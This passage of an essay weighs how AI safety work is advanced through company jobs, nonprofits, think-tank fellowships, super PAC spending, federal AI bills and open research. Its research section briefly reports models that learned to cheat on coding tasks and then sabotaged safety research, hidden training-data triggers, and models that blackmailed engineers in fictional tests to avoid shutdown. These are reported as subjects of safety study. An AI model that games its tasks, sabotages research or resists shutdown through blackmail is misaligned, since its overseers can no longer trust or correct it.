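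The resignation was only one of the causes, since OpenAI had published several worried posts of its own the weekend before. Coxon had also spent three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, and had not worked in safety. The episode is therefore a poor argument for taking a safety job in order to resign later. David Robinson, who did work on OpenAI's safety team and led its transparency work, quit that autumn and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026)). Someone who gives a warning by resigning loses access to the company, so they can do it only once.

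The company can also end the job first, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), the three said the dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts. They are not neutral witnesses, because they had just lost their jobs, but employees who saw the dismissals may become more careful whether or not the researchers' account is fair.

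### When a nonprofit loses a researcher

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit does safety work worth 10 a year and publishes all of it. A company offers the researcher a job where better models and more computing power would double this output to 20. The company publishes only half of its safety research. The other half makes only the company's own models safer, so it is worth a fifth as much. The researcher's work there would then be worth 10 + 2 = 12 a year.

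Suppose a researcher who contributes 10 units of safety at a nonprofit moves to a company, where they contribute 12. The company's second choice would have contributed 9, so the company gains 3. The nonprofit finds a replacement who is half as good as the researcher, so it loses 5. Overall, safety is worse off by 2. Comparing only the researcher's contributions in the two jobs would show a gain of 2, because it leaves out what each employer would do without them.

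If the researcher's work is worth C at the company and N at the nonprofit, and the next-best candidates would produce the shares c and n of those values, the net gain is

C(1 − c) − N(1 − n).

Each row after the first changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Gain at the company | Loss at the nonprofit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| The company publishes everything | 5 | 5 | 0 |
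| The researcher's output at the company is 40, not 20 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| The nonprofit's replacement is 90% as good | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| The company would have left the job empty | 12 | 5 | +7 |

Even if the researcher is twice as productive at the company and publishes everything, the move only breaks even, largely because the company would have hired somebody else anyway.

The calculation assumes that neither of the next-best candidates would otherwise have worked on safety. If the company's second choice takes another safety job and does work worth 4 there, the starting case improves from −2 to +2. If the nonprofit's replacement comes from another safety group, that group's loss must be subtracted, as must any harm from speeding up the company's model development. Whatever the total, the company usually gains, since it gets a better researcher, a more useful product and some credit for caring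 about safety.

Real values for c and n are hard to find. 80,000 Hours doubts that companies can easily replace the people they want, because the companies pay a lot and hire fast. But high pay shows how valuable a researcher is to the company, and a popular safety team could pay well and still have an excellent second-choice candidate. At nonprofits, the shortage of supervisors suggests that senior people are very hard to replace. If the researcher in the starting case also supervised two juniors who would each produce 2 less without guidance, the nonprofit's loss would rise to 9 and the net result would fall to −6.

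A recent graduate's move from a nonprofit to a company is more likely to be a gain, because the nonprofit can choose from many similar candidates and keeps the salary it would have paid. In effect, the company's investors are paying for an extra safety researcher.

Even the field's largest funder has trouble filling such gaps. In 2025 Coefficient Giving lost three of its longest-serving AI strategists, including Tom Davidson, who joined the research group Forethought, and Carlsmith. Its chief executive thought it was a good sign that such people had more places to work. But he wrote that the organization increasingly needed researchers who could turn big-picture ideas into plans for grants, and that it might have to rebuild a research team (Coefficient Giving).

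### Encouraging company staff to leave

By 2026, some funders were trying to draw people out of frontier AI companies. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that many people, especially staff at those companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. It launched a call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, which uses talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Its organizers point out that aviation has accident investigators and medicine has trial regulators, while AI had almost nothing similar until recently. They see a shortage of talented people as the main obstacle.

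The example above gives some support to this plan. Suppose the researcher leaves the company to found a nonprofit that would do work worth 10 a year and that nobody else would start. The company hires its second choice and loses 3, so the move gains 7. New organizations often fail, though. If p is the chance of success and failure produces nothing, the move is worth 10p − 3, which is a net gain only if p is above 30%. A founder who can supervise others may do better, because the new organization could employ some of the graduates whom existing groups lack the capacity to train.

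Those benefits depend on where the new organization finds its staff. If it hires experienced people from other nonprofits, it causes the same kind of loss that companies cause when they hire them. Coefficient Giving has also encouraged its grantees to budget for higher salaries, although it does not expect to match company pay when hiring its own staff. Higher pay can keep people from leaving for a company and attract skilled people from other industries. But when two nonprofits bid for the same researcher, donors pay more for the same work.

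People who leave a company also lose access to its unreleased models and inside information, unless the company agrees to keep sharing them. Many keep their shares for a while, because employees of private companies can often sell only at certain times. This would matter little to someone starting a training program, but would be a serious problem for someone who wants to publish independent judgments of their former employer.

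## Access to government and money in elections

Governments can make rules for every AI company, including those that safety-minded directors, founders and employees cannot influence from inside. People in AI safety have tried to affect those rules by supplying expertise to officials, helping sympathetic people get government jobs, and spending money to elect or defeat candidates.

A published report on chip smuggling is a public good, while private briefings and government jobs are rival. Fellowships are a partial exception because an outside organization pays the salary, so a congressional office can take a fellow without giving up a staff hire. But the fellow still competes with colleagues and lobbyists for the member's attention. Elections are the most rival, since each seat has one winner and most campaign advertising is useless after the vote.

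### Think tanks and fellowships

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and about $39 million more in 2021. The first grant was nearly twice the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. CSET studies subjects such as China's AI industry and the supply chain for advanced chips. It publishes most of its work for free, including translations of Chinese policy documents, which competing think tanks can also use.

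People from CSET also joined the Biden administration. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, left for the White House in 2021, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had both worked at CSET, held senior technology posts. Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to make policymakers better informed about AI, so the grants count mainly as support for a public good. But a think tank that hires well-connected experts can expect some of them to go into government.

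Matheny became head of RAND in 2022. RAND is a much older research organization that does much of its work for government agencies, so its researchers already had relationships with them that a new group would need years to build. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, pays for fellows with knowledge of AI and other technologies to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

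In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI staff across Washington through Horizon, including fellows in Congress and at the Department of Defense. Critics told him that the fellows could steer lawmakers toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. They also worried that licensing rules would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the funder did not choose or place the fellows, and Horizon said it did not tell them which policies to support.

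Two months later, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. RAND replied that it gave officials technical advice, as it does on many subjects, and that donors did not decide its findings.

These replies answer the charge that Open Philanthropy gave orders, but a funder can also affect policy by choosing which kind of expert to pay for, even if every expert is honest and independent. This applies to industry too, since Politico also found that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. Removing all the fellows would not have given congressional offices neutral advice, because an office without a technical adviser would probably rely more on lobbyists.

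### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, was openly hostile to the safety movement. Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to work for Anthropic. Sacks used the company's hiring of former Biden officials as an argument against it, so connections that had been useful in 2023 were now a liability.

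The change of president did less damage to expertise that anyone could use. The new officials could still read CSET's reports, and a presidential transition does not remove congressional staff. Fellows and advisers in the executive branch were much more exposed to the change.

The administration eventually changed its mind about some of the risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. After months of dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws, the White House ordered a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the cyber abilities of new models before release.

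On June 12, the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, thought officials had apparently been surprised and had to improvise. One model's abilities seem to have influenced the White House more than years of briefings had. The briefings may still have helped officials decide what to do once they wanted to act, but the officials' apparent surprise gives little reason to think the briefings had prepared them.

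### Two networks of super PACs

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 and raised more than $100 million. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network supports light regulation of AI and a single national standard.

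Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs the rival network, Public First. He and his colleagues created it explicitly to counter Leading the Future, according to Newsday. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. Anthropic (2026) explained that large sums were going to opponents of AI safeguards and that few organized groups were working on the other side. It gave another $20 million in July and says that Public First Action cannot use either gift to influence an election. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*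 (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

Each network can plausibly claim to be responding to the other side. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, argued in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws. Public First was in turn a response to Leading the Future.

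In mid-April 2026, Transformer, a publication that tracks federal election filings, counted $8.15 million in spending by groups favoring light regulation and $3.56 million by groups favoring stronger safeguards. By late June, about eleven weeks later, its totals were about $22 million and $28 million, an almost eightfold increase for the safety side.

Attacks from the industry also helped Public First Action raise money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this arrived in ten days in late June. The organizers credited a backlash against the other side's spending. They have an interest in saying so, but the timing fits because the most expensive AI contest of the year had just ended.

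### New York's 12th district

That contest was the Democratic primary for the U.S. House seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers. He said the race began with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him.

Leading the Future spent first. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that it had spent $1.95 million on attack ads, while a group on the safety side had spent $602,208 supporting Bores. Public First Action, which wanted Bores to win, paid for a poll that gave him 20% of the vote, one point ahead of another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Given the sponsor's interest and the small margin, the poll was weak evidence that he was ahead.

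By the June 23 vote, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua. Estimates vary with the groups they include. Rogelberg reports $19 million from all the safety-minded super PACs, while Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks combined, including money spent against Bores. The safety side spent much more than its opponents on any of these counts. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, the most expensive House primary of the year.

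City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reports that Bores lost to Lasher by roughly four percentage points. Lasher had been the favorite. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul supported him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million. The result therefore doesn't show that $8 million had more effect than $19 million, because Bores might have lost without the attack ads.

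The result was also bad for anyone who wanted less regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Gizmodo noted, and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. He told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Public First's $15 million therefore went toward electing one supporter of the law over another. Bores might have championed the issue more energetically and persuaded other members of Congress, but the two would probably have voted alike on many bills.

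Both networks were also trying to influence politicians in other districts. Kovacevich thought that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry would become a target, and that Public First wanted to show that they would have support. Leading the Future's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections and gained a reputation for ending political careers. Fairshake was losing that reputation, however. In March 2026, it spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in an Illinois Senate primary, and she won, Fortune (2026) reported. Leading the Future might have gained a similar reputation if Bores had lost badly with nobody defending him.

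### The November results

After June, the networks spent more cautiously. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, more than 40% of it into the Bores race. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had noticed how much the public disliked AI and its data centers.

Across the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest sums in Sataua's list of competitive November races went to candidates who lost:

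| Race | Candidate supported | Main backer | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Florida 25th, House | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th, House | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Montana 1st, House | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
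| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

The South Carolina figure includes money from a second super PAC that promotes data centers. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points, so the AI industry's support may have hurt Graham. In Florida, Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future and still lost.

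*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans supported by either network lost as Democrats won control of Congress, and much of that was probably due to a national swing that would have happened without any AI money. Victories are equally hard to interpret, because Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would usually have won anyway.

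Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the money may have led politicians to keep quiet about AI or to seek the support of one network, effects that don't appear in election results.

### The dispute over the Great American AI Act

While the two networks fought over New York, the safety movement was divided over a bill. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal safety rules for the largest AI developers and, for three years, overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

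The draft included much of what safety groups wanted. Large developers would have had to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, CAISI's annual budget could have risen from $15 million to $100 million. Her office said the bill would turn the main state safety laws into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

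ARI still opposed the draft. Carson called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had started running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, a few days before the draft appeared. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also objected to the limits on states.

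Bullock took a position between the two sides. He thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but that passing it as written would do more harm than good. He worried most that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI would be more dangerous and the public might demand more. He expected courts to read the ban on state laws broadly, so it might also block some rules protecting children from chatbots. He thought most of the AI safety community would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

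The decision to oppose the draft depended partly on what would happen if it failed. Suppose that the existing state laws are worth 20 to safety, the draft is worth 40 after subtracting the state laws it would block, and a later federal law would be worth 80. If q is the chance of getting that later law, waiting is worth

80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q.

This is better than 40 if q is above one third. But if Bullock was right and the draft was worth less than the state laws, safety groups should have rejected it even with no hope of a better one. Delay also makes a better law less valuable, because it has less time to prevent harm.

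### One campaign or many

AI policy writer Anton Leicht used this dispute in *The Flood* to argue that the safety movement had put too much money and influence into too few organizations. Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers went public. Many would want to spend on politics, but only a handful of advocacy groups could use large donations well, and most of those followed the same strategy.

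Part of his argument is that a single safety network is easy to describe, attack and raise money against. If the network endorses a candidate, opponents have a reason to fight that candidate, both to keep an advocate out of Congress and to protect their own reputation. They can ruin a campaign with enough hostile attention for much less than the network spent, so a large donation could leave a candidate worse off.

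Leicht also thought that the escalation frightened politicians who had not yet taken a side. He reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take positions on AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), however, found no sign in the New York result that future candidates would be afraid to support AI safety. Both could be right, because a politician from a safe Manhattan seat has less to fear from attack ads than one who expects a close election.

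Leicht's remedy was to fund many independent groups with different allies and policies. A Republican who worries about China might listen to a national security group but avoid one with Democratic donors. A left-wing populist might refuse to meet anyone with ties to AI companies. A federal law will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, so it needs supporters who disagree about most other things. The groups would sometimes oppose each other, which Leicht welcomed because nobody yet knows which safety policies are best.

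Leicht used the Trahan–Obernolte draft as his example of what a narrow movement loses. In its ads, ARI criticized the draft's limits on state laws and ignored its safety provisions. One ad ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. A politician who saw this might decide that proposing a compromise on AI safety was not worth the trouble. A separate safety group that favored the draft could have defended Trahan. Leicht admitted that he liked the draft, which may have made the lack of such a group seem more serious to him.

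The existing groups have a good case for staying together. According to Leicht, they expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and Democrats can't win without labor unions and child safety advocates. Those allies would not give up state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. The same broad coalition also helped defeat a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The groups believe that public concern about AI is growing and that a later bill would be better.

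A united campaign can also bargain more effectively. Legislators have little reason to meet one safety group's demands if they know another will accept a weak bill. A united campaign also helps when opposition is expensive. Unless someone opposed Leading the Future in New York, it would have gained a reputation for ending political careers, but ten small groups might each have left the job to the others.

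Leicht replied that extra money does the most good when spent persuading politicians to start caring about AI safety, and much less when spent trying to win elections for them. The New York race supports this, since $19 million failed to elect a well-known champion in a low-turnout primary. But it is only one race, and it offers little evidence of what the same money would have achieved if Leicht's proposed groups had spent it persuading officials.

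New groups are also hard to build. Leicht says they need experienced political staff, a reputation in Washington and time to test their messages, and that good staff will want to make their own tactical decisions. A donor who funds ten groups must find ten capable leaders and accept that some will oppose the donor's favorite bill. The best reason to start now is that a new group can't build a reputation in the last month before a vote. Donors can still support Public First, which can respond when one candidate comes under heavy attack.

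### What the access produced

A group can improve a law in two ways, by changing what it says or by making it more likely to pass. Suppose that without the group a bill is worth v and has a chance p of passing, and that with the group these become v′ and p′. The group's contribution is

p′v′ − pv = p(v′ − v) + (p′ − p)v′.

The first term is the value of better text, and the second is the value of a better chance of passing. Suppose a bill is worth 50 and has a 40% chance of passing, and a safety group persuades its sponsors to add audits that make it worth 70. If the chance stays the same, the group has added 8. If the audits lose votes and the chance falls to 30%, the group has added only 1. If the chance falls below about 29%, the group has done harm. The technology trade group NetChoice objected to the audits in the Trahan–Obernolte draft, so the risk of losing votes is real.

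Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency rules were almost word for word the same as those in California's SB 53, which is good evidence that people who helped write the California law also shaped the text of a federal proposal. They did not need a contact in Trahan's office to do this, because a published law is a public good that any legislator's staff can copy.

There is much less evidence that access made the federal proposal possible. Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would support overriding state laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber abilities had motivated her to support the bill. Safety groups' earlier work may have helped her understand the danger, but another group's briefing or the news might have done the same.

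ARI's ads probably did not decide the draft's fate either. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Leicht himself thought the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway. Parts of it survived in a separate bill on audits and transparency reports, which House members from both parties introduced in July, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

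The safety movement can claim more credit for defeating the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws. Days before the vote, the proposal's sponsor agreed a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but she then withdrew her support, and the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Pressure from the coalition may therefore have mattered a lot just before the vote, even though the margin makes it look as if no single group did. Child safety groups and state officials contributed to that pressure, and they would have opposed the proposal without help from people worried about AI catastrophes.

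Access more clearly changed the text of Biden's 2023 executive order. The White House was already working on AI rules and had obtained voluntary promises from leading companies that July, so it would very likely have issued some kind of order without RAND. RAND's contribution was limited to what its advice added to the wording, and the order lasted less than 15 months. The government's AI testing institute, which began in the same period, continued under a new name after the order ended. By 2026, a Republican and a Democrat were proposing to give it more than six times its budget.

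## Open safety research

An AI company can use a published safety method without asking anyone, so a grant for one good paper can make several companies' models safer, which is hard to do from a seat on one company's board. But whoever funds open research gets only a small part of the benefit and can't make anyone use the results.

### One method and its users

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep a language model from learning bad habits from its training data. The researchers worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, and at two universities and Britain's AI Security Institute. Their method addresses emergent misalignment, in which further training a finished model on a narrow set of examples can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start giving hostile answers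 to unrelated questions.

The remedy is to add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and to leave it out when people use the model. In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They propose that because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training changes the model's general behavior less. An instruction calling the model a malicious, evil assistant likewise prevented most of the hostility that training on insecure code otherwise caused.

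Anthropic tried the method on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then begun to sabotage safety research. A line of text inviting the model to cheat removed the sabotage, although the model still cheated. A milder line, saying that the task was only to make the grading program pass, worked as well and was more practical. Anthropic then started using the method to train Claude. In June 2026, *Inoculation Adapters* built on the method but reported that its instructions often failed to bring out harmful traits, perhaps because the models refused. The researchers therefore tested ten rewordings to find a stronger one.

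None of these users had to pay Tan and colleagues or ask their permission. But Anthropic would probably have had the method without them. In a post on parallel research, Anthropic credited Tan and colleagues with the name and mentioned a third team with a similar idea. Another paper from the same month, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), added a way to choose the instruction with little compute. Developers can test many instructions on the model before training and keep those that bring out the unwanted trait most strongly. Tan and colleagues may have brought the method into use only a little sooner than others would have, though they also tested it on problems such as hidden triggers planted in the training data by an attacker.

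### Why companies pay for too little

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that a firm without some market power can't capture the value of the ideas it produces, because basic ideas are public goods.

Suppose that each of five companies would gain 10√x if somebody spent x on open safety research. A company paying alone should stop when one more unit of spending brings it only one unit of benefit. That happens when

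5/√x = 1, so x = 25.

The five companies together gain 50√x, so they would do best to continue until

25/√x = 1, so x = 625.

One company acting for itself pays for a twenty-fifth of the research that would be best for all five together. Once it has spent 25, the other four have no reason to add anything. The exact ratio depends on the made-up formula, which leaves out the public, who would also be safer.

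Companies do publish some research, and Bostrom lists several reasons. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator keeps a short lead. Doing original work also helps a company's staff understand what others discover. Researchers like to build a reputation, so a company that lets them publish can hire better people. However, the pursuit of reputation favors papers that impress other researchers, which may not be the papers that make models safer. Donors fund some of the research that companies don't do.

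### Counting the papers

In 2026, a project with a grant from BlueDot Impact tried to count the safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and to separate AI safety from neighboring subjects such as fairness and truthfulness. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

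| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The project then searched the full texts for ties to any of the safety organizations, training programs and funders on a list. It found them in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could get. The organizations on the list were producing or supporting far more papers, but their share had fallen from more than half to about 16%. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the safety movement. The project estimated that it had missed about a tenth of the ties to organizations, too few to change these findings.

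An organization's rank depends on which papers count as its own. When the project credited each paper to the organization that seemed to have led it, MATS came first with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it counted every paper with at least one author from an organization, DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often help with papers that others lead. The rules also favored fellowships over companies, because a fellowship could get credit for a paper that only thanked it, while a company had to supply the leading authors.

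*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured safety as a share of each company's own output, using a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, and the author thought someone judging only by current output might rank the two equally. But Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company started to write more about its products. The comparison with DeepMind is weaker still, because companies are much more selective about what they post on their blogs than about what they list in an index of papers.

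Conference counts leave out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work. The count includes only nine papers on AI control, for example, although Redwood Research and others work on it. It also gives a paper that changed how companies train models the same weight as one that nobody used. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used a broader database, also found that safety research was a tiny part of all AI research, at least up to 2023, although it was growing fast.

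### Safety research that speeds up AI

Publishing a safety method also helps companies build more capable products when the method makes models more useful. The best-known dispute over this is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT's release.

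Christiano argued that researchers had to build a simple method like RLHF before they could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, rely on many of the same techniques. He also thought that others would have developed RLHF before long. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

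A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had about the same effect as $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano thought people were mainly reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to progress they had not noticed. He expected that a model trained to imitate good sample conversations would have caused much the same excitement.

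Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. In the comments on the post, the critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase might bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, and that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go toward general AI. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks.

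Under the earlier made-up assumption that a year of preparation cuts the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, losing ten weeks would add about 0.8 points. RLHF would have been worth that added risk if it improved later safety research enough to cut the risk by more than that. Nobody has measured whether it did, and the two sides disagree about whether the later research can work at all.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved so badly that the critic doubted it could succeed as a product. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which, if true, would suggest that RLHF mattered a lot commercially.

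Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway also weakens his case for the benefits of the work. If his team only made the method available a year sooner, both the harm and the benefit are smaller. He accepted that timing matters, and said that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make something happen sooner.

### Choosing not to publish

Bostrom's 2017 paper treats openness as several separate choices. He thought sharing safety techniques and an organization's goals was probably good. Sharing code and scientific ideas worried him more, because it shrinks the leader's advantage: developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to add to a finished system. A developer a year ahead can add it and still be first, while one a month ahead would have to give up its lead.

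Secrecy is also risky because it could help a small group keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) called the fear of concentrated power justified and noted that people in AI safety disagreed about openness. Bostrom's division is hard to apply to RLHF, which is both a safety technique and a way to build a better product.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls this policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI wanted to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal, and it could not predict what else the answers might make possible. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding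 errors without making computers faster, or probability theory, which later helped researchers invent modern machine learning.

MIRI also found that its researchers thought more freely when they did not have to check every idea for danger before mentioning it to a colleague. It expected outsiders to get little from half-finished ideas. And unlike publishing a result, keeping it secret was a decision MIRI could reverse later.

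The policy had substantial drawbacks, which MIRI listed when it announced the change. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, outside scientists could give less feedback, and donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved support. Late publication would also leave other researchers less time to use the results.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that its main private project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Because the work was private, researchers elsewhere could do little to help him find out and could unknowingly repeat the same mistakes, whereas a published failure would have saved them some time. The failure doesn't prove that secrecy was the cause, since a lot of ambitious public research fails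 too.

MIRI changed course again in 2023 and put policy and public communication ahead of research. It explained that it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and that officials and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it had expected. In a note to the announcement, one dissenter thought that research was still what MIRI could do best. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was setting up teams for the new strategy. It had previously kept its ideas private, but was now trying to reach as many people as possible with its arguments.

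AI companies now decide for themselves what to release, and outsiders rarely learn what they held back. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gives secondhand evidence from a few safety researchers at DeepMind that it was becoming harder to get permission to publish. Anthropic has published some unflattering results. It reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. It later described how it looked for the cause so that it could improve its safety training.

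Anthropic's reluctance to publish research on capabilities fits Bostrom's argument, but a company would do the same for commercial reasons. Anthropic loses little by sharing a method that makes every chatbot less hostile, but it could lose customers by sharing the details of how it trains a model to program better. Readers cannot tell from the published papers alone how often a safety result stayed private because it was dangerous, and how often because it was embarrassing or commercially valuable.

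### Getting a published method into use

Inoculation prompting was unusually easy to adopt. It needs only a line of text in the training data, it doesn't slow the finished model, and people at Anthropic were already studying it. Bostrom describes the opposite case, a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company in a close race would be very unlikely to use such a system, no matter how well researchers had documented it.

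Outside researchers can make companies more likely to adopt a method by making it cheaper. They have less control over whether a company gives someone time to test it on an unreleased model, or whether managers accept a worse product in exchange for more safety. Even MIRI, when asked how its results would reach real systems, said this would depend partly on its relationships with the leading AI teams at the time.

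Suppose a published method is worth 100 if a certain company uses it, and the chance of that is 10%. A safety engineer inside the company who has time to test new methods raises the chance to 30%, so each method's expected value rises from 10 to 30. The engineer therefore adds 80 a year if outside researchers publish four such methods a year, and nothing if they publish none. A funder who has already paid for a lot of research may gain more by helping such an engineer than by paying for another paper.

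The engineer's job is positional, but it doesn't have to include a vote on the board. Some methods don't need a friendly insider either, since governments could require companies to use them. Such requirements work best for methods that inspectors can check, and they take much longer to introduce than a line of text takes to add.

### The value of one more paper

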